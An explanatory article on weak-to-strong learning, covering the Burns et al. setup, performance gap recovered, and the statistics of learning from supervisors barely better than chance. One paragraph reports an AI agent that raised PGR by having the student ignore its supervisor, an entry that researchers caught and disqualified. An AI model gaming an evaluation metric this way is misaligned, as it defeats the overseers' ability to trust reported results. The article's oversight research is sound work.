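# Weak-to-strong learning from supervisors barely better than chance

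## What it means to learn from a supervisor barely better than chance

In weak-to-strong learning, a capable model learns a task from labels produced by a less capable model. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" for an email or "cat" for a photograph. Many of the weaker model's labels are wrong, and researchers measure whether the capable model copies the mistakes or outperforms the weaker one. In the extreme case, the labels beat a coin flip by only a percentage point or two. Labels that poor can still lead a learner to the right answer, or they can leave it with no way to find it, and their accuracy alone does not determine which.

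### The training recipe

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set out what became the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It uses a small and a large language model, both pretrained (already trained to predict huge quantities of text), and a task with known correct answers, called the ground truth.

They first fine-tuned the small model, the supervisor, on ground truth. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on one task. The supervisor then labeled examples it had not trained on and got some of them wrong. Next, the team fine-tuned the large model, the student, only on the supervisor's labels. Last, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground truth to find out how well it could do with correct labels. That copy's accuracy is called the strong ceiling, and it is usually below 100%. Later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*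 (2025) kept the same three training runs.

Companies steer chatbots largely by having people rate the outputs and then reinforcing whatever they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues asked what happens when a model writes a million lines of intricate code and no person can tell whether the code is safe or does what the user wanted. Compared with such a model, they wrote, humans will be "weak supervisors". Nobody could run that experiment directly, so they used a small model as an analogy for the people and a large model as an analogy for the superhuman system. This setup works with any pair of models and doesn't require waiting for human labelers. The experimenters also have the ground truth, so they can check how well the large model did. People supervising a superhuman model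 would not have the ground truth, and therefore would have no strong ceiling to compare against.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that a student trained to agree with its supervisor can still outperform it, because a large pretrained model may already represent the task internally. The labels then only have to indicate which of its existing abilities is wanted. In most of their experiments, students did outperform their supervisors. They also listed ways in which their analogy to humans supervising superhuman models may make the method look better than it is. A future model trained on large amounts of human writing could predict human mistakes far better than today's large models predict those of small ones, and so be more likely to copy them. The students' pretraining text also contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks, whereas no text contains superhuman ones.

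### Noise rate, edge and the gap recovered

In a task with two equally common classes, such as judging whether statements are true or false, someone who guesses without reading will be right half the time, which is chance accuracy. The noise rate η is the probability that a supervisor's label is wrong. The edge γ is how far the supervisor's accuracy exceeds one half, so η = 1/2 − γ. A supervisor that is right 51% of the time has a noise rate of 0.49 and an edge of 0.01.

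The quantity 1 − 2η, which equals 2γ, turns up constantly in the theory, and it has a simple reading. If the errors are random, a 51% supervisor produces labels just like those of a person who knows the answer to 2% of the questions and tosses a coin for the other 98%. (The 2%, plus half of the 98%, makes 51%.)

An edge this small is hard to measure. On a test of 1,000 two-choice questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 51% is little evidence of an edge. The test would need about 10,000 questions for 51% to be two standard deviations above chance. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, counts a learner as noticeably better than guessing if its edge is at least one divided by some polynomial in the size of the input, so the edge may shrink as problems grow, but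 not exponentially fast.

To score the student, Burns and colleagues introduced the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 51%, the strong ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 60%. The student gained 9 of a possible 39 points, so PGR is about 23%. PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it reaches the ceiling.

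PGR should be interpreted carefully when the supervisor is near chance. The student in this example recovered almost a quarter of the gap but still gets two in five questions wrong. If the supervisor had scored 58%, the same student would have a PGR of only 6%. PGR falls below zero when training on weak labels leaves the student worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that outcome in 11 of 19 tests on ImageNet-C, a collection of deliberately degraded photographs.

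A high PGR also doesn't prove that the student learned from its supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents search for training methods to raise PGR. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it had the student pick that answer and ignore the supervisor. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry.

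### Chance with many classes, or unequal ones

With K equally common classes, a guesser is right one time in K. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 categories, so chance is 0.1%. Burns and colleagues ran one experiment on ImageNet with a supervisor that was 56.6% accurate. That would be less than 7 points above chance on a true-or-false task, but it is more than 500 times chance on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't test near-chance supervision. Chance is also far below 50% in their chess experiments, in which the model names the best move, because a position often allows about thirty legal moves.

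A better measure than distance from 1/K is the gap between the probability of the true label and that of the most common false one, because the true label needs to be the most likely. If a supervisor choosing among ten kinds of animal labels cats "cat" 11% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong name comes up 9.9% of the time. The gap is 1.1 points, so "cat" will pull ahead given enough independent labels for the same photograph. If the supervisor instead labels cats "cat" 45% of the time and "dog" 50% of the time, its accuracy on cats is four and a half times chance, but the gap is minus 5 points, and collecting more labels only makes "dog" look more certain. With two classes the gap is (1 − η) − η = 2γ, so the edge is a special case of this quantity.

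Accuracy is also misleading when the classes are unequal in size. If 95% of transactions are honest, a program that always answers "honest" scores 95% but doesn't help find fraud. Suppose a supervisor checks 1,000 transactions, catches 40 of the 50 frauds and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 honest ones. Its accuracy is only 89.5%, but it is more useful than the program. The usual fix is to average the accuracy on each class, here 80% for frauds and 90% for honest transactions, which gives 85% against a chance level of 50%. Experimenters can also balance the data beforehand. Burns and colleagues turned their 22 language datasets into two-class tasks with roughly equal classes. In a test on computer code, Wen and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, because otherwise a model could have scored well by judging difficulty alone. They also chose their small model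 partly because it did better than random on the tests.

### Three questions that 51% does not answer

Discussions of weak supervision tend to conflate three questions: whether unlimited labels would determine the truth and, if so, how many a learner needs and whether a practical algorithm can find the answer in a reasonable time.

Two hypothetical supervisors label statements as true or false, and both are right 51% of the time, but they make different kinds of errors. The coin-flip labeler starts with the correct answers and reverses 49% of them at random, regardless of the statement. Blum and colleagues use this model, called random classification noise, in which every label has the same independent probability η < 1/2 of being flipped. The consistent labeler applies a fixed, mistaken rule, marking a statement as true whenever it has more than twelve words. On this set of statements, that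 rule happens to be right 51% of the time.

If a learner receives 10,000 labels from the coin-flip labeler, the true rule will match about 5,100 of them and an unrelated rule about 5,000, each with a standard deviation of about 50. With a million labels, the counts are about 510,000 and 500,000, and the standard deviation is only 500. The true rule fits best, and its lead becomes clearer as labels accumulate. With the consistent labeler, the word-count rule fits all 10,000 labels and the true rule fits 5,100, so extra labels only add evidence for the wrong rule. A perfect supervisor whose task was to pick out long statements would have produced the same labels, so no method that uses only the statements and labels can tell the two situations apart.

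This is why more data can hurt. Burns and colleagues point out that a student fitted naively to unlimited weak labels should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. That holds for the consistent labeler but not for the coin-flip labeler, because the student can't predict from a statement whether its label will be flipped, so its best prediction of the next label is the truth. When the team built artificial supervisors of equal accuracy, some with random errors and some with patterned ones, the resulting students differed greatly.

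The verdict on the consistent labeler may not hold if pretraining has left the student with a short list of plausible rules that doesn't include word count. The truth may then be the best match among the remaining rules, even though the labels agree with it only 51% of the time. The student's preference among rules before it is trained on any labels is its prior. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives a case in which a student with 60% accuracy reaches 75% after being trained by a supervisor with 70% accuracy. The accuracies alone don't explain this result, and the paper explores the explanation that the two models have different knowledge.

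Even a great deal of information about a supervisor and its student may not show whether training helped. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two worlds with identical inputs, identical scores from two supervisors and identical behavior from the trained students. The worlds differ only in the correct labels, which are hidden. In one world, the first supervisor has a mean squared error of 3.25 and its student has 4.25, so training did harm. In the other, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so training helped. Without correct labels, any procedure for deciding whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however much unlabeled data it has. Li and Cai work out how many correct labels are needed to decide.

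The truth can be recovered from the coin-flip labeler's labels, and the number of labels needed depends on the labeler's edge over chance and on how many rules the learner must choose among. This number does not measure computing time. As *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes, the classic theory derives the number of examples needed from the richness of the collection of rules, but the method behind the result may amount to trying every rule in turn.

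In the noisy parity problem, a learner can have enough labels to identify the true rule but still be unable to find it by brute force in practice. Each input is a string of n zeros and ones. The true rule picks out a hidden set of positions, and the correct label is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd. Blum and colleagues observe that under random classification noise, a number of labels proportional to n is enough to make the true rule the best fit with high probability. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) makes the same point for noise rates close to one half, although the number of labels needed grows as the supervisor's accuracy approaches chance. But finding the best fit by brute force means checking all 2^n possible rules, which is about 10^30 for n = 100.

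Without noise, ordinary algebra recovers the rule quickly, because adding two inputs position by position (with 1 + 1 = 0) gives a new input whose correct label is the sum of the two labels. With noise this fails, because errors compound as labels are added. If each label is wrong with probability η, a sum of s labels is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s/2. For a 51% labeler, the sum of two labels is right 50.02% of the time and the sum of three 50.0004%. Blum and colleagues found a way to use shorter sums, but for inputs of length n their algorithm needs 2^O(n/log n) labels and as much time, which is only slightly better than exponential. A later refinement needs little more than n labels but takes longer to run.

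*Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, September 2026) reports that these two algorithms were still the best known after more than 20 years. That does not prove that a fast method cannot exist, and long-standing beliefs about difficulty can be wrong. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, a month later, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about the difficulty of a different problem.

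## How many labels are needed when errors are random and near one half

The coin-flip labeler is the easiest bad supervisor to analyze, because its mistakes have nothing to do with the question. Take a candidate rule that gives the wrong answer on a share e of all inputs. Where the rule is right, it disagrees with the supervisor's label only if the noise flipped that label, which happens with probability η. Where the rule is wrong, it disagrees only if the noise left the label alone, with probability 1 − η. Its overall rate of disagreement with the labels is therefore

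(1 − e)η + e(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)e

When the supervisor is right 51% of the time, a rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, compared with 49% for the true rule and 50% for an unrelated one. The noise doesn't change the ranking of the rules, but it multiplies every gap between their disagreement rates by 1 − 2η, or 2γ, which is 0.02 here.

Detecting a gap fifty times smaller takes 2,500 times as many labels, because the random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of observations. Random label noise therefore multiplies the number of labels needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the probability that a label is wrong.

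### Choosing among a million rules

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, can be used to calculate how many labels are enough. For m independent yes-or-no observations, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by t or more is at most 2exp(−2mt²).

Suppose a learner has N candidate rules, one of them true, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. It wants to end up with a rule that is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, and it will accept a probability δ of failing. Any rule worse than that has an expected disagreement more than (1 − 2η)ε above the true rule's. If every rule's observed disagreement lands within half that distance of its expected value, no bad rule can overtake the true one. Putting t = (1 − 2η)ε/2 into Hoeffding's inequality and adding up the chances of failure over all N rules gives at most 2N exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2),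 which is no more than δ once

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who introduced the random classification noise model in 1988, proved this bound. The table shows the bound for a million rules, with ε at 10% and δ at 1%.

| Supervisor's accuracy | 1 − 2η | Price of noise, 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels that suffice for a million rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 4 | 15,000 |
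| 60% | 0.2 | 25 | 96,000 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 | 380,000 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,500 | 9.6 million |
| 50.1% | 0.002 | 250,000 | 960 million |

If a correct label costs a dollar, a label from a 51% supervisor is worth buying only at about 0.04 cents or less.

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so the number of rules matters much less than the edge. At 51% accuracy, going from a million rules to a trillion raises the labels needed from 9.6 million to about 16 million, whereas halving the edge raises them to 38 million. But the number of rules can be very large. If describing a rule takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, and the formula gives about 350 billion labels. A student whose prior has already narrowed the candidates to a million needs tens of thousands of times fewer labels.

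The learner can pick the best-fitting rule without being given η. But as Bshouty and Haddad (2024) point out in *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning*, it needs an upper limit on η below one half to determine when it has enough labels. Without that limit, a learner whose labels seem random can't distinguish a useless supervisor from one whose edge is too small to have shown up yet.

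The count also assumes that each label's error is independent of the others. Asking a deterministic model the same question 2,500 times gives the same label every time, so the repeats add no information.

### What a label is worth in bits

Information theory gives a second way to reach the same law. The correct answer to a balanced yes-or-no question is worth one bit. An answer that is wrong with probability η is worth 1 − H(η) bits, where

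H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

is the uncertainty that remains about the truth after the learner has seen the label. H reaches its maximum of 1 at η = 1/2 and is flat there, so a small step γ away from one half lowers it only in proportion to γ². Working out the curvature gives

1 − H(1/2 − γ) ≈ 2γ²/ln 2 ≈ 2.9γ²

It takes about 5 labels to get one bit of information from a supervisor that is right 75% of the time, and about 34 from one that is right 60% of the time. At 51% accuracy, each label carries 0.00029 bits, so one bit takes about 3,500 labels.

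Suppose the equivalent labeler, who knows 2% of the answers and tosses a coin for the rest, marked the answers they knew. Each question would then yield 0.02 bits on average, so one bit would take 50 questions instead of 3,500. Without such marks, most of what a near-chance supervisor knows is lost because nobody can tell which answers it knew. A supervisor that reliably says "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer therefore gives about 70 times as much information per question as one with the same knowledge that always guesses.

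Picking one rule out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, so it requires at least 69,000 labels that are 51% accurate, far fewer than the 9.6 million in the table. Part of the difference arises because two rules that differ on a tenth of inputs are harder to tell apart than two that differ on half of them, and the rest arises because the Hoeffding argument overestimates the number of labels needed.

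### Why the target error enters only once

Angluin and Laird's bound has ε² in the denominator, and a more careful comparison reduces it to ε. Suppose a rival to the true rule is wrong on 1% of inputs. The two rules give the same answer on the other 99%, so every flipped label there counts equally against both. Of 10 million labels from a 51% supervisor, only about 100,000 can separate the rules. The true rule should match about 51,000 of those and the rival 49,000. That lead of 2,000 has a standard deviation of about 320, so it is large enough to tell the rules apart. The Hoeffding argument ignores the shared errors and treats each rule's total separately, with a standard deviation of about 1,600, which makes the same lead look like weak evidence.

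In general, mε labels bear on the comparison and each is worth about (1 − 2η)², so m has to grow like 1/(ε(1 − 2η)²). No cleverer method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, prove that a learner needs at least on the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

labels, which matches the best earlier bound for ordinary data. Their version holds even for a learner that receives its examples as quantum states. Here d is the VC dimension, which takes over the role of ln N when there are infinitely many rules. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane, d is 3: some sets of three points can be split in all eight ways, but no set of four can be split in all sixteen.

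Arunachalam and de Wolf's worst case for noise-free labels shows where the single ε comes from. One very common input makes up a share 1 − 4ε of the data, and d rare inputs split the remaining 4ε equally. The rare inputs can have any combination of labels, so knowing one label doesn't help predict another. To get its error down to ε, the learner must get at least three quarters of the rare labels right, which takes a number of bits proportional to d. Only a share 4ε of the examples involve a rare input, so even with perfect labels the learner needs on the order of d/ε examples. Arunachalam and de Wolf use a different proof for noisy labels, but in this construction noise reduces the information from each rare example from one bit to about 0.7(1 − 2η)² bits.

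In some papers, the number of labels grows with 1/(1 − 2η) rather than its square. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) gives about d/((1 − 2η)ε) labels for learning a halfspace, a rule that compares a weighted sum of d features with a threshold. The square is missing because ε is the excess error measured on the noisy labels, which is 1 − 2η times the true error. If the supervisor is 51% accurate, a true error of 10% appears as 0.2%. Restating the bound in terms of true error adds another factor of 1/(1 − 2η), which restores the square.

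### When computing costs more than data

These counts leave out the computation needed to find the best rule, which is often manageable. Many learning algorithms, called statistical query algorithms, need only averages over the data, such as how often a feature occurs with a positive label, and not individual examples. If labels are coded as +1 and −1, random flips multiply the average of any feature times the label by 1 − 2η, so the algorithm can divide by that factor to correct for them. It must then measure the average 1/(1 − 2η) times more precisely, which takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that every algorithm of this kind can be made to tolerate random noise with only a polynomial increase in labels and computing time.

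That route can still use more labels than necessary. For halfspaces whose rarer class has probability close to the target error ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that about 1/ε labels are enough in principle, while any fast statistical query algorithm needs about 1/ε². *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023), by the same team, finds the same gap for halfspaces with no inputs close to the boundary. Both papers prove the gap at a noise rate of one third and only for restricted families of algorithms, so another kind of fast algorithm might close it. When the two classes are balanced and the inputs are normally distributed, fast algorithms come close to the minimum number of labels.

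The noisy parity problem is much harder. On random inputs, any two different parities agree exactly half the time. This helps the learner in one respect, because no wrong parity is almost right. For inputs of length 100, the Hoeffding argument shows that 1.5 million labels from a 51% supervisor are enough to single out the true parity among 10^30. But a wrong guess also gives no hint about which parity to try next, and a computer that tested a billion billion parities a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. The averages that a statistical query algorithm relies on are useless here, and Blum and colleagues use this to show that no such algorithm can learn parities efficiently.

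The algorithm of Blum and colleagues avoids the full search by adding examples together in a planned order. It cuts each input into blocks, say four blocks of 25 digits. It starts with about 134 million labeled examples and groups those with identical last blocks. Within each group it picks one example and adds it to all the others, digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0, which turns their last block into zeros. It does the same for the third block and then the second. The remaining inputs are zero outside the first block, and each is the sum of eight original examples. One of them is likely to be a 1 followed by 99 zeros. The correct label of that input shows whether the first position belongs to the secret set.

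The label the algorithm gets is a sum of eight noisy labels, so its advantage over chance falls from 1 − 2η to (1 − 2η)^8. To get a reliable answer, the algorithm has to repeat the procedure with new examples about 1/(1 − 2η)^16 times and take a majority vote. That is about 65,000 repetitions with a supervisor that is 75% accurate and about 10^27 with one that is 51% accurate. This drop in accuracy multiplies the number of labels needed in principle by 625, but it multiplies the work of this version of the algorithm by more than 10^22. Using two blocks of 50 digits would reduce each sum to two labels, but a single pass would then need 2 quadrillion examples.

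Blum and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their algorithm does not meet the usual standard for efficiency, because its resource use grows faster than any polynomial in 1/(1/2 − η), where η is the noise rate. Bshouty and Haddad likewise describe it as an algorithm for a constant noise rate only.

An ordinary computer can learn a small parity by checking every candidate. If the secret set has only three positions out of 1,000, there are about 166 million candidates, and half a million labels from a 51% supervisor are enough to identify the right one. The problem gets harder as the number k of secret positions grows. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the best known method takes time n^(ck), where n is the total number of positions and c is a constant below 1. This is faster than brute force but still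 exponential in k.

### Correcting the loss for known noise

Neural networks learn by minimizing a loss, a smooth penalty that depends on how much probability the model gave to the label, rather than by counting disagreements. With unlimited labels from a 51% supervisor, a sufficiently flexible model will still favor the right answer on every input, though with only 51% confidence. A less flexible model has to fit some inputs less well to fit others better, and noise can change which trade-off has the lowest loss.

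Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues published a fix in 2013. Let L(y) be the model's loss if the label is y, and L(ȳ) its loss if the label is the opposite. When both classes have the same noise rate, the corrected loss is

[(1 − η)L(y) − ηL(ȳ)] / (1 − 2η)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. The true label's loss has weight (1 − η)/(1 − 2η) when the observed label is right, which has probability 1 − η, and weight −η/(1 − 2η) when it is wrong, which has probability η. Its average weight is therefore ((1 − η)² − η²)/(1 − 2η) = 1. By the same calculation, the wrong label's loss has an average weight of zero.

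The correction removes the bias but can't add information. At 51% accuracy, the weights are 25.5 on the label received and −24.5 on its opposite, so flipping one label changes the corrected loss by 50 times the difference between the two labels' losses. The variance, and therefore the number of labels needed to average it out, grows like 1/(1 − 2η)². Because one weight is negative, a large network that memorizes its training labels can also become so certain of each one that the loss on the opposite label goes to infinity, which sends the corrected loss to minus infinity while the model learns nothing.

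Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the same correction to training on preferences, where a label records which of two answers a person liked better. DPO, short for direct preference optimization, trains a language model directly on such pairs to make the preferred answers more likely. The paper assumes that each preference is reversed with the same known probability, written ε there and η here. The resulting error in the model's parameters is at most on the order of

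(1/(1 − 2η)) × √(d/n)

for n pairs and d parameters. Since n sits under a square root, keeping the error fixed takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many pairs. This guarantee covers models in which training adjusts only a final linear layer, and only if the original model's answers are varied enough. For a full neural network, the bound has an extra term that more data doesn't remove.

In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 pairs and reversed 40% of them at random, with a separate sentiment classifier supplying the ground truth. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. By the 1/(1 − 2η)² law, 10,000 pairs are equivalent to about 400 clean ones at 60% accuracy, as in this test, and to only four at 51%. The equivalent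 of 400 clean pairs was apparently enough here because the model had already been fine-tuned on film reviews.

Conservative DPO, a popular alternative, has a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus sign, and it scored only 0.83. It discourages the model from being too sure of any label. But on average its loss equals that of ordinary DPO with 2η(1 − η) of the labels wrong, so a noise rate η of 40% has the effect of 48%. When the team instead trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the conservative loss did help, scoring 0.87 against 0.78 with no correction, but the corrected loss did better at 0.94.

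Near chance, the correction requires a very accurate estimate of the noise rate η. If the true rate is 0.49 and the estimate is 0.48, the average corrected loss is three quarters the loss on the true label and one quarter the loss on the wrong one, as if a quarter of the labels were still wrong. If the estimate is 0.495, the wrong label's loss gets a weight of minus one half, and training rewards extreme confidence. Chowdhury and colleagues chose η by cross-validation, keeping the value that worked best on held-out data. Distinguishing 0.49 from 0.48 that way takes thousands of held-out examples even if their labels are correct, and far more if the same supervisor labeled them.

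## Which errors leave the truth recoverable

The label counts above hold for a supervisor that is equally unreliable on every question. Most supervisors are less accurate on some questions than on others, and their average accuracy can then be a very poor predictor of the student's final accuracy.

Suppose a supervisor labels statements as true or false. It is right 49% of the time on 90% of the statements and 80% of the time on the other 10%, so its average accuracy is 0.9 × 49% + 0.1 × 80% = 52.1%. The student gets many labels for each statement, with independent errors, and learns whichever label is more common. With enough labels, it learns the correct answer for the 10% of statements where the supervisor is usually right and the wrong answer for the rest, where 51% of the labels are wrong. The student's accuracy is then 10%. If the supervisor were 52.1% accurate on every statement, the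 student would reach 100%.

| Labels per statement | Student's accuracy, uneven errors | Student's accuracy, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| 5 | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| 101 | 48% | 66% |
| 2,501 | 24% | 98% |
| 10,001 | 12% | 100% |

With five labels per statement, the student improves on the easy statements faster than it gets worse on the hard ones, so uneven errors look harmless. An experimenter who stopped at five labels would wrongly conclude that more labels help.

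Conversely, a supervisor that is worse than guessing on average can still train an accurate student. If the supervisor is right 51% of the time on 90% of the statements and 20% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy is 47.9%, but its student reaches 90% accuracy.

### Errors that depend on the input

Random classification noise, also known as symmetric noise, has the same error rate η for all inputs. Under class-conditional noise, the rate depends only on the true class, as when a supervisor misses 30% of frauds but flags only 5% of honest transactions. Under instance-dependent noise, the rate η(x) depends on the input x. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely than a clear one to be mislabeled.

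For two classes, unlimited labels are enough to recover the truth if the noise rate η(x) is below one half at every input, because the more common label at each input is then correct. The learner doesn't need to know η(x). Without that guarantee, a statement labeled "true" 51% of the time might be true with a noise rate of 0.49 or false with a noise rate of 0.51, and collecting more labels won't reveal which.

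Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, extended this to tasks where even the ground truth is uncertain, such as predicting a disease that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have. If p(x) is the true probability of "yes" and the supervisor flips both answers at the same rate η(x), the probability p̃(x) of seeing the label "yes" satisfies

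p̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2η(x)) × (p(x) − 1/2)

The noise pulls the probability toward one half but never past it, so the best guess stays the same. Menon and colleagues also showed that a student's excess error on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2η_max) times its excess error on the noisy labels, where η_max is the highest noise rate at any input. If the supervisor is 51% accurate on its hardest inputs, that factor is 50, so a student within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels could still be 5 points below the best possible accuracy on the true ones.

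The result requires a student flexible enough to represent the best rule, and it covers only plain accuracy, where the cutoff is a probability of one half. The noise shifts every other cutoff. Suppose a clinic wants to order a scan whenever the chance of disease exceeds 10%. With a noise rate of 0.3, a true probability of 10% produces 34% "yes" labels, and with a noise rate of 0.4 it produces 42%. The clinic would have to know the noise rate η(x) for each patient to put the cutoff in the right place.

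### When one class attracts more errors

Let ρ₊ be the probability that the supervisor labels a true "yes" as "no", and ρ₋ the probability that it labels a true "no" as "yes". The standard condition for recovering the truth under class-conditional noise is ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. If the two classes are equally common, the supervisor's accuracy is 1 − (ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, so the condition is met whenever the supervisor is better than chance. With this kind of noise, any accuracy above 50% can therefore be enough.

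Recovering the truth may take extra work, though. If ρ₊ is 0.7 and ρ₋ is 0.2, the supervisor is 55% accurate. It labels true "yes" inputs "yes" 30% of the time and true "no" inputs "yes" 20% of the time. A student that learns the majority label will therefore answer "no" to everything and score 50%. If the noise rates are known, the student's cutoff can be set at 25%, and it can then answer every question correctly.

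If the noise rates are unknown, the labels have more than one possible explanation. The supervisor may make the errors just described, or it may make none. If it makes none, 30% of the first group and 20% of the second really are "yes", and "no" is the best answer for both groups. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes the general problem, in which mixing a little of one class into the other and adjusting the noise rates to match gives exactly the same observed data.

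In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Clayton Scott, Gilles Blanchard and Gregory Handy resolve the ambiguity by assuming mutual irreducibility, which means that neither class is a mixture containing some of the other. This rules out the noise-free explanation, in which both classes contain inputs from both groups. Under this assumption, and if most labels are correct on average, the truth is recoverable even when the noise rates are unknown and unequal and the two classes overlap. They point out that the assumption is equivalent to attributing as much of the confusion as possible to the supervisor's errors. Justifying it would require some reason from outside the labels.

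When the noise rates depend on both the input and the true class, the usual requirement is that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) be less than 1 at every input. As *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* notes, this keeps the label informative at each input rather than merely correct on average. Yet it isn't enough. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved it with a task that has only three inputs. Two have certain answers, and the third comes in two versions:

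- In one world, the true answer to the third input is "yes" two thirds of the time, and the supervisor changes a quarter of those to "no".
- In the other, the true answer is "no" two thirds of the time, and the supervisor changes a quarter of those to "yes".

Both supervisors label the third input "yes" exactly half the time, so a learner can't distinguish the two worlds however many labels it sees, and any fixed answer will be wrong in one of them. In general, if ρ is the upper limit on ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x), no method can guarantee an excess error below ρ/16 from noisy labels alone. Inputs with certain answers let a learner estimate class-conditional noise rates, but they don't help here because the learner can't infer the rates at one input from those at another.

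Researchers make the truth recoverable by assuming some structure in the errors. *MIND* (2026) treats a model's mistakes as a mixture of a few error patterns, each with its own fixed table of which classes it confuses. The tables can be worked out from the noisy labels if the student's internal features contain regions that isolate each pattern and the true label is the most likely one within each pattern. The guarantee depends on these assumptions, which can't be confirmed from the noisy labels.

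### More than two classes

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that when every input has a certain true answer among K classes, the most common label is right everywhere if and only if the true label is more likely than each wrong label at every input. If the supervisor spreads its errors evenly, it can be wrong on any share of labels below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. If it labels every cat it gets wrong as "dog", the limit for cats is 50%.

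When the right answer is uncertain, recovering it requires stricter conditions on the supervisor's errors. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the animal is a cat with probability 40%, a dog with 35% and a fox with 25%, so the best answer is "cat". A supervisor that always recognizes dogs and foxes but calls a fifth of cats "dog" would label such photographs "cat" 32% of the time and "dog" 43% of the time. The most common label would be wrong, even though the supervisor identifies each kind of animal correctly at least 80% of the time.

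Zhu and colleagues proved that only one kind of noise preserves the best answer whatever the true probabilities are. The supervisor's error rate may vary between inputs, but at each input it must be the same for every true class, and the errors must be spread evenly over the wrong classes. For two classes, this is the condition Menon and colleagues used.

### How much signal each input carries

The factor 1 − 2η, which set the price of random noise, has a counterpart for individual inputs. Zhu and colleagues call it relative signal strength. It compares the best answer's lead in the labels with its lead in the truth. For two classes it is

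(p̃(x) − 1/2) / (p(x) − 1/2), or 0 if that is negative

With two classes and a certain true answer, the signal strength is 1 − 2η(x) where the noise rate η(x) is below one half, and 0 elsewhere. With more classes, we divide the correct answer's lead over each rival in the labels by its lead in the truth, and the signal strength is the smallest of these ratios. For example, suppose the answer is certainly B and the labels are 30% A, 60% B and 10% C. B leads A by 30 points and C by 50 in the labels, and leads both by 100 in the truth, so the signal strength is 0.3.

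Let ε be the share of inputs whose signal strength is κ or less. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method trained on n noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below

(K − 1)/K × ε + (a term on the order of 1/(κ√n))

They then analyzed the simplest possible method, which ignores the noise and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its excess error is at most on the order of

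ε + (1/κ) × √(V/n)

where V is a multi-class version of the VC dimension. This assumes that the labeled examples are independent draws and that the student's set of rules includes the best rule for the noisy labels. It also assumes that the student can find the best-fitting rule, which may be computationally hard. More labels shrink the second term in both formulas, and a weak signal κ raises the number needed by 1/κ², the same law as for random flips. The first term doesn't depend on n at all.

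Since the two formulas nearly match, Zhu and colleagues describe ignoring the noise as nearly minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a much better worst case. With only two classes, however, the gap between the formulas can be large. In the 52.1% example, ε is 0.9, so the lower bound on error is 45%, while the student that ignores the noise has an error of 90%. A student that knew which statements were hard could guess at random on those and reach 55% accuracy instead of 10%. With ten classes, the two limits differ by only a tenth.

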